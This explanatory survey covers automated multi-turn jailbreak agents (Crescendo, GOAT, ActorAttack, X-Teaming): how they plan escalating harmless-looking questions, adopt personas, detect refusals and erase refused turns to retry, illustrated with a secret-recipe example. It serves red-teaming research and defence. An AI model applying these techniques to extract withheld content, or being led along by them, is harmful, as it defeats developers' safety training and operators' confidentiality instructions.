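# Conversational attacker agents: planning, backtracking and strategy switching in automated red-teaming

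## What a conversational attacker agent is and how it is tested

A conversational attacker agent is a language model, or a few working together, that tests another model, the target, by conversing with it. The agent starts with a goal, usually to obtain text that the target should withhold. It plans how to reach that goal, chooses each message based on the target's replies, rewrites messages that the target refuses, and may switch to a different approach. Researchers build these agents because human testers are slow and expensive. They have not settled how much the planning helps, because a simpler attacker that always escalates in the same gradual way also often succeeds.

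The agents probe a model's safety training, which teaches it to decline requests its developer considers harmful or against policy. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, list the usual training methods: supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers). A jailbreak is a message or series of messages that gets a safety-trained model to comply with such requests. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for these failures, and developers can use the ones it finds to train the model's next version.

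Most of this work assumes black-box access, which means the attacker can only send text to the target and read its replies. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) specify that the attacker has no access to the target's parameters, word probabilities, hidden states, safety classifiers or system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the service). An attacker with white-box access can also read some of the model's internals.

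Black-box access varies between interfaces. A programming interface may let the caller edit the model's earlier replies, while an ordinary chat window may not. This matters for any attacker that deletes a refused turn and tries again.

### From single prompts to dialogues

Early jailbreaks were either prompts people wrote by hand or strings of odd-looking tokens that a program optimised over hundreds of thousands of queries, mostly with white-box access. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and score and writes a new prompt.

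In PAIR, the attacker has a record of every earlier attempt, but the target receives each prompt with no conversation history. With at most 90 queries per goal, PAIR succeeded on 48% of goals against a version of GPT-4, 88% against the open model Vicuna-13B, and none against Claude 2.

One reason to go further was realism. Pavlova and colleagues point out that people who chat with a model rarely perfect a single query. They rephrase their requests and mix several techniques in one conversation.

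Spreading a request over several turns may also help an attacker evade a safeguard that inspects messages one at a time, because no single message need contain the whole request. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra turns help simply by giving the attacker more chances. They used controlled ablations, experiments that vary one element and hold the rest fixed, and found evidence that success depends more on how the attacker organises the request across turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries.

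In April 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, the method that made dialogue attacks prominent, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Crescendo opens with an innocuous question near the goal and escalates in small steps, building on what the target has just written. The researchers first ran it by hand on public chat services, then automated it with GPT-4 as the attacker.

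In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues published the most cited evidence that single-prompt testing had been missing vulnerabilities, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of a small Llama model. Up to three people tried each goal, each for at most 30 minutes. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, the humans' success rate was between about 20 and 65 percentage points higher than that of an ensemble of six automated attacks. On the fourth, for which its developers had reported a 0% success rate under automated attack, the humans succeeded on 70.4% of goals.

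That comparison doesn't separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing several turns, because all six automated attacks were single-turn. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, was left out because no code for it was available. About 92% of the successful human attempts on the main benchmark took more than one turn, which suggests that the extra turns mattered. However, the study didn't limit any human attackers to a single turn, and Li and colleagues leave that control to future work.

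Agents meant to imitate those human testers began to appear in October 2024. They choose among techniques or plan the whole conversation.

### The general loop

These attackers look different from the outside, but one loop describes nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues write it like this:

$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}; \gamma), \quad r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \quad e_t = E(r_t, x), \quad a_t = C(H_t, e_t)$$

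The symbols have these meanings:

- $t$ is the number of the turn, and $x$ is the goal.
- $\pi$ is the strategy, the high-level guidance for the conversation. It may be a persona, a setting, a sequence of topics or just an instruction to escalate gradually.
- $H_{t-1}$ is the history, meaning all messages and replies before turn $t$. $H_t$ is the same record with the current turn added.
- $G$ is the generator, which writes the attacker's next message $q_t$. The sign $\sim$ means that it samples the message, so a second run can take a different course under the same strategy.
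- $\gamma$ is a switch between two modes. In offline mode the generator writes the whole sequence of messages before the dialogue starts; in online mode it writes each one in the light of the replies so far.
- $M$ is the target and $r_t$ its reply.
- $E$ is the evaluator and $e_t$ its signal, which may be a yes or no, a refusal flag or a score. $e_{<t}$ stands for all the earlier signals. Some evaluators read the whole history instead of the latest reply.
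- $C$ is the controller and $a_t$ the action it picks: advance to the next turn, retry this one, restart from an earlier point (often the beginning), or stop.

A fifth component, $U$, runs only when the controller picks a retry. It rewrites the current message in response to the signal, $q_t \leftarrow U(q_t, e_t)$, without changing its place in the plan.

In a harmless example, a restaurant runs a cooking assistant and has told it to keep the house sauce recipe secret. The attacker's goal $x$ is a reply that contains the recipe. The secrecy here comes from an operator's instruction rather than safety training, but the loop is the same. The strategy $\pi$ is to move from general cooking talk towards the house sauce, and the evaluator scores replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (the full recipe).

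In the first turn, the attacker asks how sauces of this type work. The assistant explains but reveals nothing secret, so $e_1$ is 2 and the controller advances. In the second turn, the attacker asks what goes into the house sauce. The assistant declines, so $e_2$ is 1 and the controller calls for a retry. $U$ rewrites the message as a question about how the sauce tastes, and the assistant reveals two ingredients while describing the flavour. The score rises to 3 and the controller advances.

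In the third turn, the attacker refers to the assistant's description and asks for help reproducing it at home, with quantities. If the assistant supplies the recipe, $e_3$ is 5 and the controller stops. If the assistant refuses and the retries run out, the controller can restart with another plan, perhaps one in which the attacker plays a guest with an allergy.

This run has three turns but used four calls to the target, because the second turn took two attempts. The attacker's budget is the number of turns, retries, restarts and calls that its designers allow, so two agents with the same turn limit can have very different budgets.

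### Four systems

Crescendo is one of four attackers that recur throughout this literature. It has a single strategy, gradual escalation. When the target refuses, Crescendo removes the refused turn from the target's history and rewords the question.

Meta's GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) gives an attacker model plain-language descriptions of seven known tactics. Before each message, the model writes out its reasoning about which tactics to use or combine.

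*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ActorAttack, which later versions of the paper call ActorBreaker. It first asks a language model for people and things connected to the goal. In the sauce example, these might be the chef who invented the sauce or the company that bottles it. It then builds a series of questions that leads from one of them towards the goal.

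*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several models. A planner drafts many different plans, an attacker carries them out, a verifier scores every reply, and an optimiser rewrites messages that did badly.

| System | Strategy | When the attacker writes its messages | What triggers a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed: gradual escalation | During the dialogue | A refusal or a content filter |
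| GOAT | Fixed set of seven tactics, with a fresh choice at each turn | During the dialogue | Nothing: the refusal stays in the conversation and the next message responds to it |
| ActorAttack | Generated for each goal | Before the dialogue, with optional revision during it | A refusal leads to rewriting; a reply that the target does not know leads to a restart |
| X-Teaming | Generated for each goal, as a set of plans | During the dialogue, following a plan | A fall in the verifier's score |

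The table follows the original designs, but reimplementations differ from them. Zhang and colleagues' version of Crescendo retries when the score is the lowest on a five-point scale, whereas the original uses a separate model to detect refusals. Their version of X-Teaming advances only when a reply beats the best score so far, while the original by Rahman and colleagues advances whenever the score has not dropped. A result for "Crescendo" or "X-Teaming" in someone else's comparison is therefore a result for a modified version.

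### Benchmarks, judges and success rates

To compare attackers, researchers need a common list of goals. HarmBench contains 510 behaviours that a safety-trained model should refuse. Few multi-turn studies run all of them. Zhang and colleagues use a standard subset of 159, and the 2024 human red-teaming study used a different selection of 240. JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 behaviours, ten in each of ten categories. It draws partly on HarmBench and an older collection, AdvBench, and comes with a recommended judge.

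A judge is the model or classifier that determines, for the reported result, whether a reply met the goal. A verifier scores replies during the conversation so that the agent can use the scores to adjust its attack. One model can do both jobs. GOAT has only a judge, which evaluates the replies after the conversation ends.

Judges make mistakes, so choosing one partly means choosing which mistakes to accept. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but counted 16% of failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, counted only 7% of failed attacks as successes but missed 47% of the real successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount, so the PAIR figures above may be too low.

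Russinovich and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge sometimes wrote that a reply had completed the task but did not mark it as a success because the content broke safety rules. They added a second judge to check the first one's reasoning.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test goals for which the judge finds at least one reply, at any turn of the dialogue, that meets the goal. Because the models sample their words, a second run at the same goal can end differently, so researchers also report ASR@k, the share of goals met in at least one of $k$ runs. ASR@k can be much higher than the ASR from a single run. If each run at a goal has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, that chance is about 89%.

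Crescendo's results show how much repeated attempts raise the success rate. On 50 AdvBench goals against GPT-4, runs succeeded 56.2% of the time on average, but 98% of the goals were achieved in at least one of ten runs. GOAT's headline figures on JailbreakBench, 97% against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo, are ASR@10, the share of goals achieved in at least one of ten attempts. Which rate matters depends on the threat, and the ten-attempt rate is more relevant when an attacker has time to keep trying.

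Different papers rarely report matching success rates, even for the same attack on the same target. For Crescendo against GPT-4o on HarmBench goals, Ren and colleagues report 62%, Rahman and colleagues 46%, and Zhang and colleagues 74% with a large budget. Differences in budget, judge, attacker model and choice of goals can produce gaps this large even when the method is the same.

The success rates also become outdated. Nearly all the figures that made these systems known concern models from 2023 to 2025, which their developers have since replaced. In 2025, X-Teaming reached 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 50 plans per goal and ten turns per conversation. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran their version against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one plan, five turns and at most 20 calls to the target, and it succeeded on 3.1% of goals. The newer target and the smaller budget both lowered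 the success rate, but these two results don't show how much each contributed. Old success rates are useful mainly for comparing attackers tested on the same target under the same conditions.

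## Planning a route of harmless-looking turns

The target would refuse if the attacker stated the goal openly, so the planner needs questions that the target would answer for anyone, ordered so that the answers together achieve the goal. ActorAttack gets its questions from people and things connected to the goal. X-Teaming invents a person with a respectable reason to ask.

### ActorAttack's tree of related names

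Ren and colleagues hypothesize that safety training leaves gaps around ordinary subjects, such as people, books and institutions, that are linked to harmful ones. The model learned many of these links from web text before safety training, but questions about the ordinary subjects look nothing like the requests in that training. Ren and colleagues call this mismatch a natural distribution shift, in contrast to ciphers, role-play and other disguises that distort a request on purpose.

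To search for the links methodically, Ren and colleagues borrow sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which holds that everything exists in a network of relationships. An "actor" is anything that exerts influence in that network. Latour gives non-human actors the same standing as human ones, so ActorAttack looks for books, media and social movements as well as individuals. They use the theory as a checklist for brainstorming, but don't compare it with simply asking a language model for related names.

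The checklist has six types of actor, which roughly follow the life of a piece of content from its origin to its regulation. For the secret sauce recipe, they might produce these names:

| Type of actor | A possible name for the sauce recipe |
|---|---|
| Creation | The chef who invented the sauce |
| Execution | The cook who makes it every morning |
| Distribution | The company that bottles it |
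| Reception | A critic who reviewed it |
| Facilitation | The farm that supplies the ingredients |
| Regulation | The rules on food labelling |

ActorAttack stores the result as a tree with the goal at its root. The six types form the first layer below the root, and the specific names are the leaves. Each name comes with a description of its relationship to the goal, and the name and relationship together make a clue. A language model fills in a new tree for every goal. In the standard set-up, ActorAttack picks three clues and builds a separate conversation from each.

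Ren and colleagues tested each type of actor alone, with three names per goal, against four targets. Distribution actors succeeded on 52% to 72% of goals, depending on the target, and regulation actors on 32% to 48%. Combining the types raised the success rate, which against GPT-4o rose from 44% with creation actors alone to 80% with all six types.

Ren and colleagues take this rise as proof that all six types are needed, because each exposes different weaknesses. But each added type also brought more names and so more conversations, which would raise the rate even if the types were interchangeable. The types also overlap a good deal. If they succeeded independently, the six separate rates for GPT-4o would combine to about 97%. The measured rate was only 80%, so goals that fail with one type of actor probably tend to fail with the others too.

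### From one name to a chain of questions

The second stage turns a clue into a conversation. The attacker model first writes a chain of short notes, $z_1, \dots, z_n$, which set out how the topic should move from the clue $c$ to the goal $x$. It writes them in order, each in the light of the ones before:

$$z_j \sim p(z_j \mid x, c, z_1, \dots, z_{j-1})$$

It then writes the questions. A good second question depends on the answer to the first, and at this point the target has not answered anything. ActorAttack gets round this with what Ren and colleagues call self-talk: the attacker model plays both sides. It writes a question $q_j$, makes up the reply $\hat r_j$ that it expects from the target, and uses that reply when it writes the next question:

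$$q_j \sim p(q_j \mid x, c, z_{1 \dots n}, q_1, \hat r_1, \dots, q_{j-1}, \hat r_{j-1})$$

The hat marks an imagined reply. Self-talk relies on the assumption that language models trained on similar data will answer the same question in similar ways. If so, the attacker can write one set of questions and use it on many targets.

In the sauce example, the clue might be the bottling company, which must know the recipe to make the sauce. The notes could start with what the company does, then move to how a kitchen recipe becomes a factory recipe, how that would work for this sauce, and finally what goes into one batch. Only the last step comes close to the secret, and by then it follows naturally from the earlier answers.

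Ren and colleagues tested how harmless such questions look by running them through Llama Guard 2, a later version of the open safety classifier, which estimates the probability that a message is unsafe. It rated ActorAttack's questions as much safer than the plainly stated goals, and safer than Crescendo's questions, in attacks on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

ActorAttack can optionally revise the chain during the real dialogue. A monitoring model checks every reply for mismatches with the imagined conversation. If the target replies that it doesn't know the answer, ActorAttack restarts from another clue, which wastes little effort because this usually happens at the first question. If the target refuses, ActorAttack rewrites the question in milder terms, drawing on the target's earlier replies. The published algorithm changes only the refused question, not the later ones.

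Most of ActorAttack's success in tests on five targets came from questions written before the target had replied. Without revision, it succeeded on an average of 72.7% of goals. With revision, the average was 81.2%. The success rate rose most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 65.5% to 78.5%, and rose four points against each of the two GPT models. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts that rewriting allows.

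### Which part of the plan does the work

In *SoK*, the 2026 survey, Li and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different parts of ActorAttack's plan. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker and 400 HarmBench goals, with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B as targets. They first varied the number of actors from one to five. Success rose with each increase on all three targets, but the gains tapered off. In a second experiment, they kept three actors and removed what the main text calls the "reasoning chains". This reduced success substantially on every target, and by more than cutting the number of actors did.

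Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning chains are the main mechanism and that having several pathways is secondary. But in their description of the set-up, they removed self-talk, the step in which the attacker imagines the target's replies. They don't say there that they also removed ActorAttack's notes on the order of topics, which are a separate step. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of imagining the target's replies than for the value of planning a sequence of topics.

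The comparison also tests self-talk more harshly than the number of actors, because an experimenter can remove self-talk completely but must keep at least one actor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between the two may differ in other methods.

Li and colleagues' result and Ren and colleagues' figures together suggest that a capable attacker model can predict a target's answers well enough to plan around them. Ren and colleagues found that ignoring the target's real replies lowered ActorAttack's success rate by 8.5 points on average, while Li and colleagues found that removing the imagined replies severely weakened the attack they tested. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because the studies used different attackers and different thresholds for success (Li and colleagues counted a score of 4 out of 5, Ren and colleagues only a 5).

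### X-Teaming's plans

A plan in X-Teaming has four parts: a persona (who the attacker claims to be), a context (that person's situation), an approach (the angle from which they ask), and a progression that gives a topic for each turn, starting with a neutral one.

Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as the planner. For each goal, it writes 50 plans in five sets of ten. From the second set on, it also receives the previous set so that it can avoid repeating those plans. By default, X-Teaming tries ten of the 50 plans, chosen at random, but Rahman and colleagues used all 50 for the two Claude models.

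For the sauce recipe, the two formats might look like this in outline:

| | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The company that bottles the sauce, which must know the recipe | A catering student who is writing coursework on regional sauces |
| Approach | None stated; the company's link to the recipe suggests the questions | Educational |
| Route | The company's work, then factory versions of kitchen recipes, then this sauce, then one batch of it | Families of sauces, then what sets the house sauce apart, then how to reproduce it for an assessed dish |
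| Written before the first turn | Every question in full | A topic for each turn |

This makes X-Teaming's plan looser than ActorAttack's, since the attacker can refer to what the target really said.

The two methods also hide the goal to different degrees. ActorAttack uses questions that need no justification, while X-Teaming gives the attacker a persona with a reason for asking. If that reason is good enough, the last message can be quite direct. In one plan from Rahman and colleagues, the attacker finishes by asking outright for the forbidden text and gives research as the reason. The earlier turns establish the persona and make that request seem less abrupt.

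The attacker may finish its plan without reaching the goal. If turns remain, X-Teaming gives the planner the goal, the current plan and the whole conversation, and prompts it to add steps. The planner may adjust the approach, but it has to keep the persona and the context, and it can't change steps already taken. The conversation then continues until the attack succeeds or reaches the turn limit, normally seven. In the sauce example, if the student has finished the three planned steps and learned only the ingredients, the planner might add a step about a dish that went wrong, which gives the student a reason to ask about quantities.

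### How different the plans are from one another

Fifty plans are only worth having if they differ. Rahman and colleagues measured this with a small language model, MiniLMv2, which converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The diversity of $n$ texts is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

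$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(\phi(s_i), \phi(s_j)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is a text and $\phi(s_i)$ is its vector. X-Teaming's plans scored 0.702 on average and ActorAttack's scored 0.278, a difference Rahman and colleagues describe as a 153% improvement.

The comparison favours X-Teaming because the two scores were computed on different kinds of text. For X-Teaming, Rahman and colleagues compared the persona, context and approach of ten random plans per goal. For ActorAttack, they compared names paired with their relationship to the goal. All the pairs for a given goal describe links to that goal, so they are bound to resemble one another, whereas a persona and its context need not mention the goal. Two ActorAttack plans could therefore lead to quite different conversations and still score as near-duplicates.

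A second measurement avoids most of this problem by comparing the messages that the attackers sent. Rahman and colleagues took three random successful messages per goal for 40 goals. X-Teaming scored 0.466 against 0.288, so it was still ahead, but by 62%. This is the better estimate of how much more varied its attacks are, although it covers only successful messages.

Ren and colleagues had used the same kind of score to show that ActorAttack was more varied than its predecessors. Across three independent runs at each goal, ActorAttack's messages scored between 0.32 and 0.36, depending on the target, and Crescendo's scored between 0.22 and 0.25. They attribute the difference to Crescendo's fixed strategy and hand-written examples, which make different runs tend to open the same way.

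### How many plans and how many turns

Rahman and colleagues also varied the number of plans and the length of the conversation. Their target was a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training on dialogues that Ren and colleagues had generated with ActorAttack. This training had already cut ActorAttack's own success rate on the model to 21.4%, which made the model a sensible choice for testing new routes. In both experiments they switched off X-Teaming's prompt optimiser, which automatically rewrites messages that do badly.

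| What varied | What stayed fixed | Setting | ASR | Goals met, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 7 turns | 10 plans | 70.7% | 29 |
| | | 40 plans | 97.6% | 40 |
| | | 50 plans | 97.6% | 40 |
| Number of turns | 10 plans | 2 turns | 19.5% | 8 |
| | | 8 turns | 92.7% | 38 |
| | | 10 turns | 87.8% | 36 |

The last column follows from the size of the test set. Rahman and colleagues used HarmBench's validation set, which is reserved for tuning a method before the main test. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) counts 41 standard behaviours in that set, while the benchmark's own paper, *HarmBench* (2024), gives 40 in its appendix. The correct figure is 41, because every percentage corresponds to a whole number of goals out of 41 and most are impossible with 40. Each goal is therefore worth 2.4 percentage points.

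Success fell by two goals between eight and ten turns, a difference that means little with only 41 goals. A 95% confidence interval around the eight-turn result, 38 out of 41, runs from roughly 81% to 97%, and the ten-turn result lies well inside it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that success fell because long conversations dilute the context that both models must track, but the drop may be due to chance.

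The two experiments are also hard to reconcile with each other. With ten plans, X-Teaming met 29 goals in seven turns but 38 in eight. If the extra turn alone caused the difference, it added nine goals, more than X-Teaming met in total with two turns. Chance probably explains some of the gap, because X-Teaming samples its messages and by default draws its ten plans at random. Repeating the experiment could easily change any of these figures by several goals.

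The rise from two turns to eight is far too large to be noise. X-Teaming's successful attacks took about four turns on average, so a two-turn limit cuts most plans off before they reach their goal. The number of turns needed also depends on the target. When Ren and colleagues raised ActorAttack's limit from two turns to five, its success rate also rose, from 51% to 84.5% against GPT-4o and from 41.5% to 78.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against the ordinary Llama-3-8B it rose only 12 points, because two turns were already enough for 67% of goals.

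More plans also clearly helped, but the experiment can't show that their variety was the reason. If all goals were equally hard and ten plans met 70.7% of them, four independent batches of ten would meet about 99%, slightly more than the 97.6% that X-Teaming reached with 40 plans. Extra attempts alone could therefore account for the whole rise. To isolate the effect of variety, an experimenter would have to compare a few plans run many times with many plans run once.

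X-Teaming needed few plans against most targets. In the main tests, with the optimiser on, the average successful attack used 1.6 plans against GPT-4o and 1.3 against DeepSeek-V3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, at 11. A large stock of plans seems to matter mainly against the most resistant targets.

### Drifting away from the goal

An attacker that keeps every turn harmless risks drifting away from its harmful goal. Ren and colleagues saw this in both multi-turn attackers they compared with ActorAttack. In sample runs of Crescendo against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the later questions moved to related subjects that no longer served the goal. The drift was worse in Chain of Attack, an earlier method that also writes its messages in response to the target. As its conversations went on, its messages had less and less to do with the goal, so Llama Guard 2 rated them as safer than those of Crescendo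 or ActorAttack. Chain of Attack succeeded on 18.8% of goals against GPT-4o, less than a third of Crescendo's rate.

The target's replies may be the cause. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes how the target's refusals and safety disclaimers can steer an attacker that reacts to each reply towards safer questions that miss the goal. The paper calls this harmfulness drift and distinguishes it from semantic intent drift, in which the meaning of the request shifts. In the sauce example, an assistant that keeps bringing up allergies might draw the attacker into a long exchange about food safety that still concerns the sauce but gets no closer to the recipe.

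To keep the target from diverting it, the attacker in *SEMA* (2026) writes its whole sequence of messages without seeing any replies, much like ActorAttack's first draft. The messages could still stray from the goal by themselves, so during training a judge scores the target's final answer for its match with the original goal, its riskiness and its level of detail. Sequences whose final answer misses that goal earn a lower reward.

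Other methods use the target's replies to check whether the conversation is still moving toward the goal. *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers targets that accept images as well as text, assumes that the replies in a successful attack grow steadily more relevant to the goal. After each unsuccessful turn, the attacker compares relevance scores to decide whether to move on, rewrite the turn or return to the previous one. Chain of Attack uses a similar rule, according to the paper, but it drifted most in Ren and colleagues' tests, so a relevance check evidently doesn't guarantee that the attacker keeps to its goal.

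The same correction can take place during training. *Not All Turns Matter* proposes TRACE, a training method that assigns credit or blame to individual turns instead of the whole conversation. In failed conversations, it penalises turns whose harmfulness and relevance to the goal depart from the pattern of successful ones. Late in failed conversations, attackers trained this way drifted much less than those trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They were also less likely to reveal the goal too early.

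X-Teaming has no separate test for drift. Its verifier gives the lowest score to both refusals and irrelevant replies, so a falling score can mean either that the target has become more likely to refuse or that the conversation has drifted off topic. The first problem calls for a gentler message and the second for a more pointed one. The score alone doesn't distinguish between them, but the verifier also writes a reason for each score, and the optimiser uses that reason when it rewrites the message.

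### When the target does not follow the plan

A conversation can also depart from the plan because the target doesn't give the answers that the plan assumed. ActorAttack's monitor catches refusals and admissions of ignorance, but it has no category for helpful answers that the plan didn't anticipate. Suppose the attacker expected the cooking assistant to describe how the bottling company adapts recipes, but the assistant talks about the company's history instead. The attacker still asks its next prewritten question, which may refer to a process that nobody has mentioned.

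X-Teaming handles this kind of surprise better because its attacker writes each message after reading the last reply. The order of topics is harder to change. When a step goes badly, the optimiser can retry it up to four times, and each retry uses one of the conversation's turns. If no retry restores the score, X-Teaming keeps the best attempt and moves on to the next step as if the previous one had worked. The planner steps in only after the planned steps run out, and even then it can't change the persona. If the assistant treats the catering student as suspicious, the attacker has to keep using that persona until the turns run out, because switching to another requires a different plan.

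## Detecting a refusal, taking back a turn and rewriting it

The agent has to detect a refusal, decide whether to keep it in the conversation, and find another way to ask. Crescendo checks for refusals, while X-Teaming checks for falling scores, so they can react differently to the same reply.

### What counts as a refusal

In a flat refusal, the cooking assistant replies that it can't share the recipe. In a filter block, a separate program classifies the message or the reply as unsafe and stops it. Crescendo treats a block as a refusal, even though the model may have complied. When Russinovich and colleagues ran the attack by hand on Google's Gemini service, a filter intervened on two of ten tasks although the attack had worked on the model itself, which they confirmed through the API without the filter. An agent that sees only the block may therefore rewrite a question that had succeeded.

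Partial answers are harder to classify. The assistant might describe what usually goes into sauces of this kind and add that the exact recipe is confidential. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reply can decline the final request and still give the attacker useful information. An evasive answer doesn't help the attacker, even though it is friendly and contains no refusal.

Some defences produce replies that fit none of these descriptions. Circuit breakers, a form of safety training, disrupt a model's internal processing when it begins to write harmful text. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests directly to a model with circuit breakers, and one of its replies was a long run of broken words and symbols.

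### Keywords, judges and scores

The detector that takes the least compute searches the reply for typical refusal phrases, such as an apology or "I cannot". In one experiment on Llama-2 70B, Russinovich and colleagues used only the first word, treating the probability of "I" as the probability of refusal and the probability of "Sure" as that of compliance. This suited Llama-2 because its refusals usually began with "I", but a cooking assistant might begin a helpful answer with "I love this sauce". Keyword searches also miss replies that fail to do the task without using a refusal phrase, such as evasive answers and broken text. Russinovich and colleagues cite such false positives as a reason to use a language model to judge success.

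A yes-or-no judge is a language model that reads the whole reply and decides whether the target refused. It can recognize refusals in unusual wording, but it has to label every partial answer as either a refusal or not. The judge has also had safety training, and Russinovich and colleagues, who used GPT-4 for all their judges, report that such models sometimes resist evaluation tasks. They give no error rate for their refusal judge.

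A graded score can record partial answers. On X-Teaming's five-point scale, a 2 covers replies that give a warning or stay general, and a 3 covers replies that engage with the request without fulfilling it. But a finer scale also gives the verifier more chances to be inconsistent. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used one model to give each reply both a risk score from 0 to 100 and a verdict on whether the attack had succeeded. The model labelled one attack successful at a score of only 35.

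| Detector | Failures it tends to miss | Useful replies it tends to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Evasive answers, broken text and refusals in unusual words | Answers that open with an apology or a warning |
| Yes-or-no judge | Partial answers that withhold what the attacker needs | Partial answers that reveal something new |
| Fall in a graded score | A refusal that follows another refusal, since the score has not fallen | Answers that the verifier happens to mark a point lower |

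If the detector misses a refusal, the refusal stays in the target's history and the agent bases its next question on a reply that didn't help it. A false alarm makes the agent discard a useful reply and use up one of its retries. Some false alarms are tolerable if the agent has many retries, but not if it has only one or two.

A refusal left in the history may also make later refusals more likely. Russinovich and colleagues gave Llama-2 70B one of its own earlier replies a sentence at a time and measured how likely it was to comply with the next request. The probability rose as they added sentences, except where a sentence indicated that the subject was sensitive. An outright refusal indicates this more strongly, so it would probably have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

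### Crescendo's two histories

The automated version of Crescendo keeps one history for the target and another for the attacker. Each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the goal, its own history and the target's last reply. It summarises the reply and writes a new question.
2. The program adds the question to both histories and sends the target its version of the conversation.
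3. The refusal judge reads the reply. If it finds a refusal or a filter block, the program deletes the question from the target's history and returns to step 1. The question stays in the attacker's history, with a mark to show that the target refused it or a filter blocked it.
4. If the judge finds no refusal, the program adds the reply to the target's history. The success judge then decides whether the reply meets the goal and estimates, as a percentage, how much of the task it accomplishes. A second judge checks the first one's reasoning. The verdict and the summary go into the attacker's history.

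In the sauce example, where the attacker is refused the ingredients and asks about the taste instead, the two histories develop like this:

| Event | Target's history | Attacker's history |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant explains how such sauces work | The first question and the full answer | The first question, a summary of the answer and a verdict: goal not met, 10% |
| The assistant declines to list the ingredients | No change | The same, plus the second question, marked as refused |
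| The assistant describes the taste and mentions two ingredients | The first and third questions, with full answers | All three questions, the refusal mark, two summaries and a new verdict: goal not met, 40% |

The target's conversation history no longer contains the customer's request for the ingredients, but the attacker keeps a record of the failed question and can avoid asking it again in similar words.

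Crescendo allows ten rephrasings across the whole run. After the tenth, a refusal stays in the target's history and the conversation continues. In the published pseudocode, a refused question also uses up a round. With the default of ten rounds, the run would therefore end before the rephrasing limit could take effect.

### Who controls the history

An attacker can take back a turn only if it controls what the target sees of the earlier conversation. With a typical API, the client sends the earlier messages with every request, so the attacker can erase a refused turn by leaving it out of the next request.

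In a chat window, how an attacker takes back a turn depends on the service's features. When Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo by hand, they used the edit functions in ChatGPT and Gemini to change a rejected question and resend it. On services without such a function, they started a new conversation, which removes the refusal but also discards all earlier progress.

Erasing a turn changes only the conversation history sent to the target next. The provider's servers have already received the refused question and produced the refusal, so the provider's logs may still hold both. How long they stay there depends on the provider's retention policy.

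Novikova and colleagues suggest using such records as a defence. The service could store refused exchanges, or a short summary of them, and show these to the model or a separate monitor. For the cooking assistant, the record would show that the customer asking about taste had just tried to get the ingredients. They didn't test this defence, so its effect on attackers and on ordinary customers who rephrase a question is unknown.

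### Whether taking back turns helps

Attackers that backtrack have high success rates, but those rates don't show how much the backtracking contributes. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo through PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit. They set up 20 runs for each of ten goals and allowed ten turns and ten backtracks per run. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of runs against the ordinary Llama-3-8B and 54.2% against a version with circuit breakers. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of only 3.8% for a range of single-turn attacks.

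The contrast suggests that a defence trained on single prompts protects much less well against dialogues. It doesn't show the effect of backtracking, because every run had the same backtracking allowance. The rates are also uncertain. Most of those for individual goals are impossible with 20 counted runs, so some runs must be missing from the totals. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the model scoring the replies didn't always apply their definition of success, so they manually carried out the five attacks they studied in detail.

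*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) used a lower backtrack limit in a much larger set of runs. It used PyRIT to generate 7,525 Crescendo conversations against four open models, with at most eight turns and two backtracks in each. The attack succeeded in 69.6% of them, and successful conversations took 3.3 turns on average. Two backtracks were evidently enough for frequent success against these targets. But the targets, attacker model and judge all differed from those in the circuit-breaker study, so we can't tell from the two results whether eight more backtracks would have helped.

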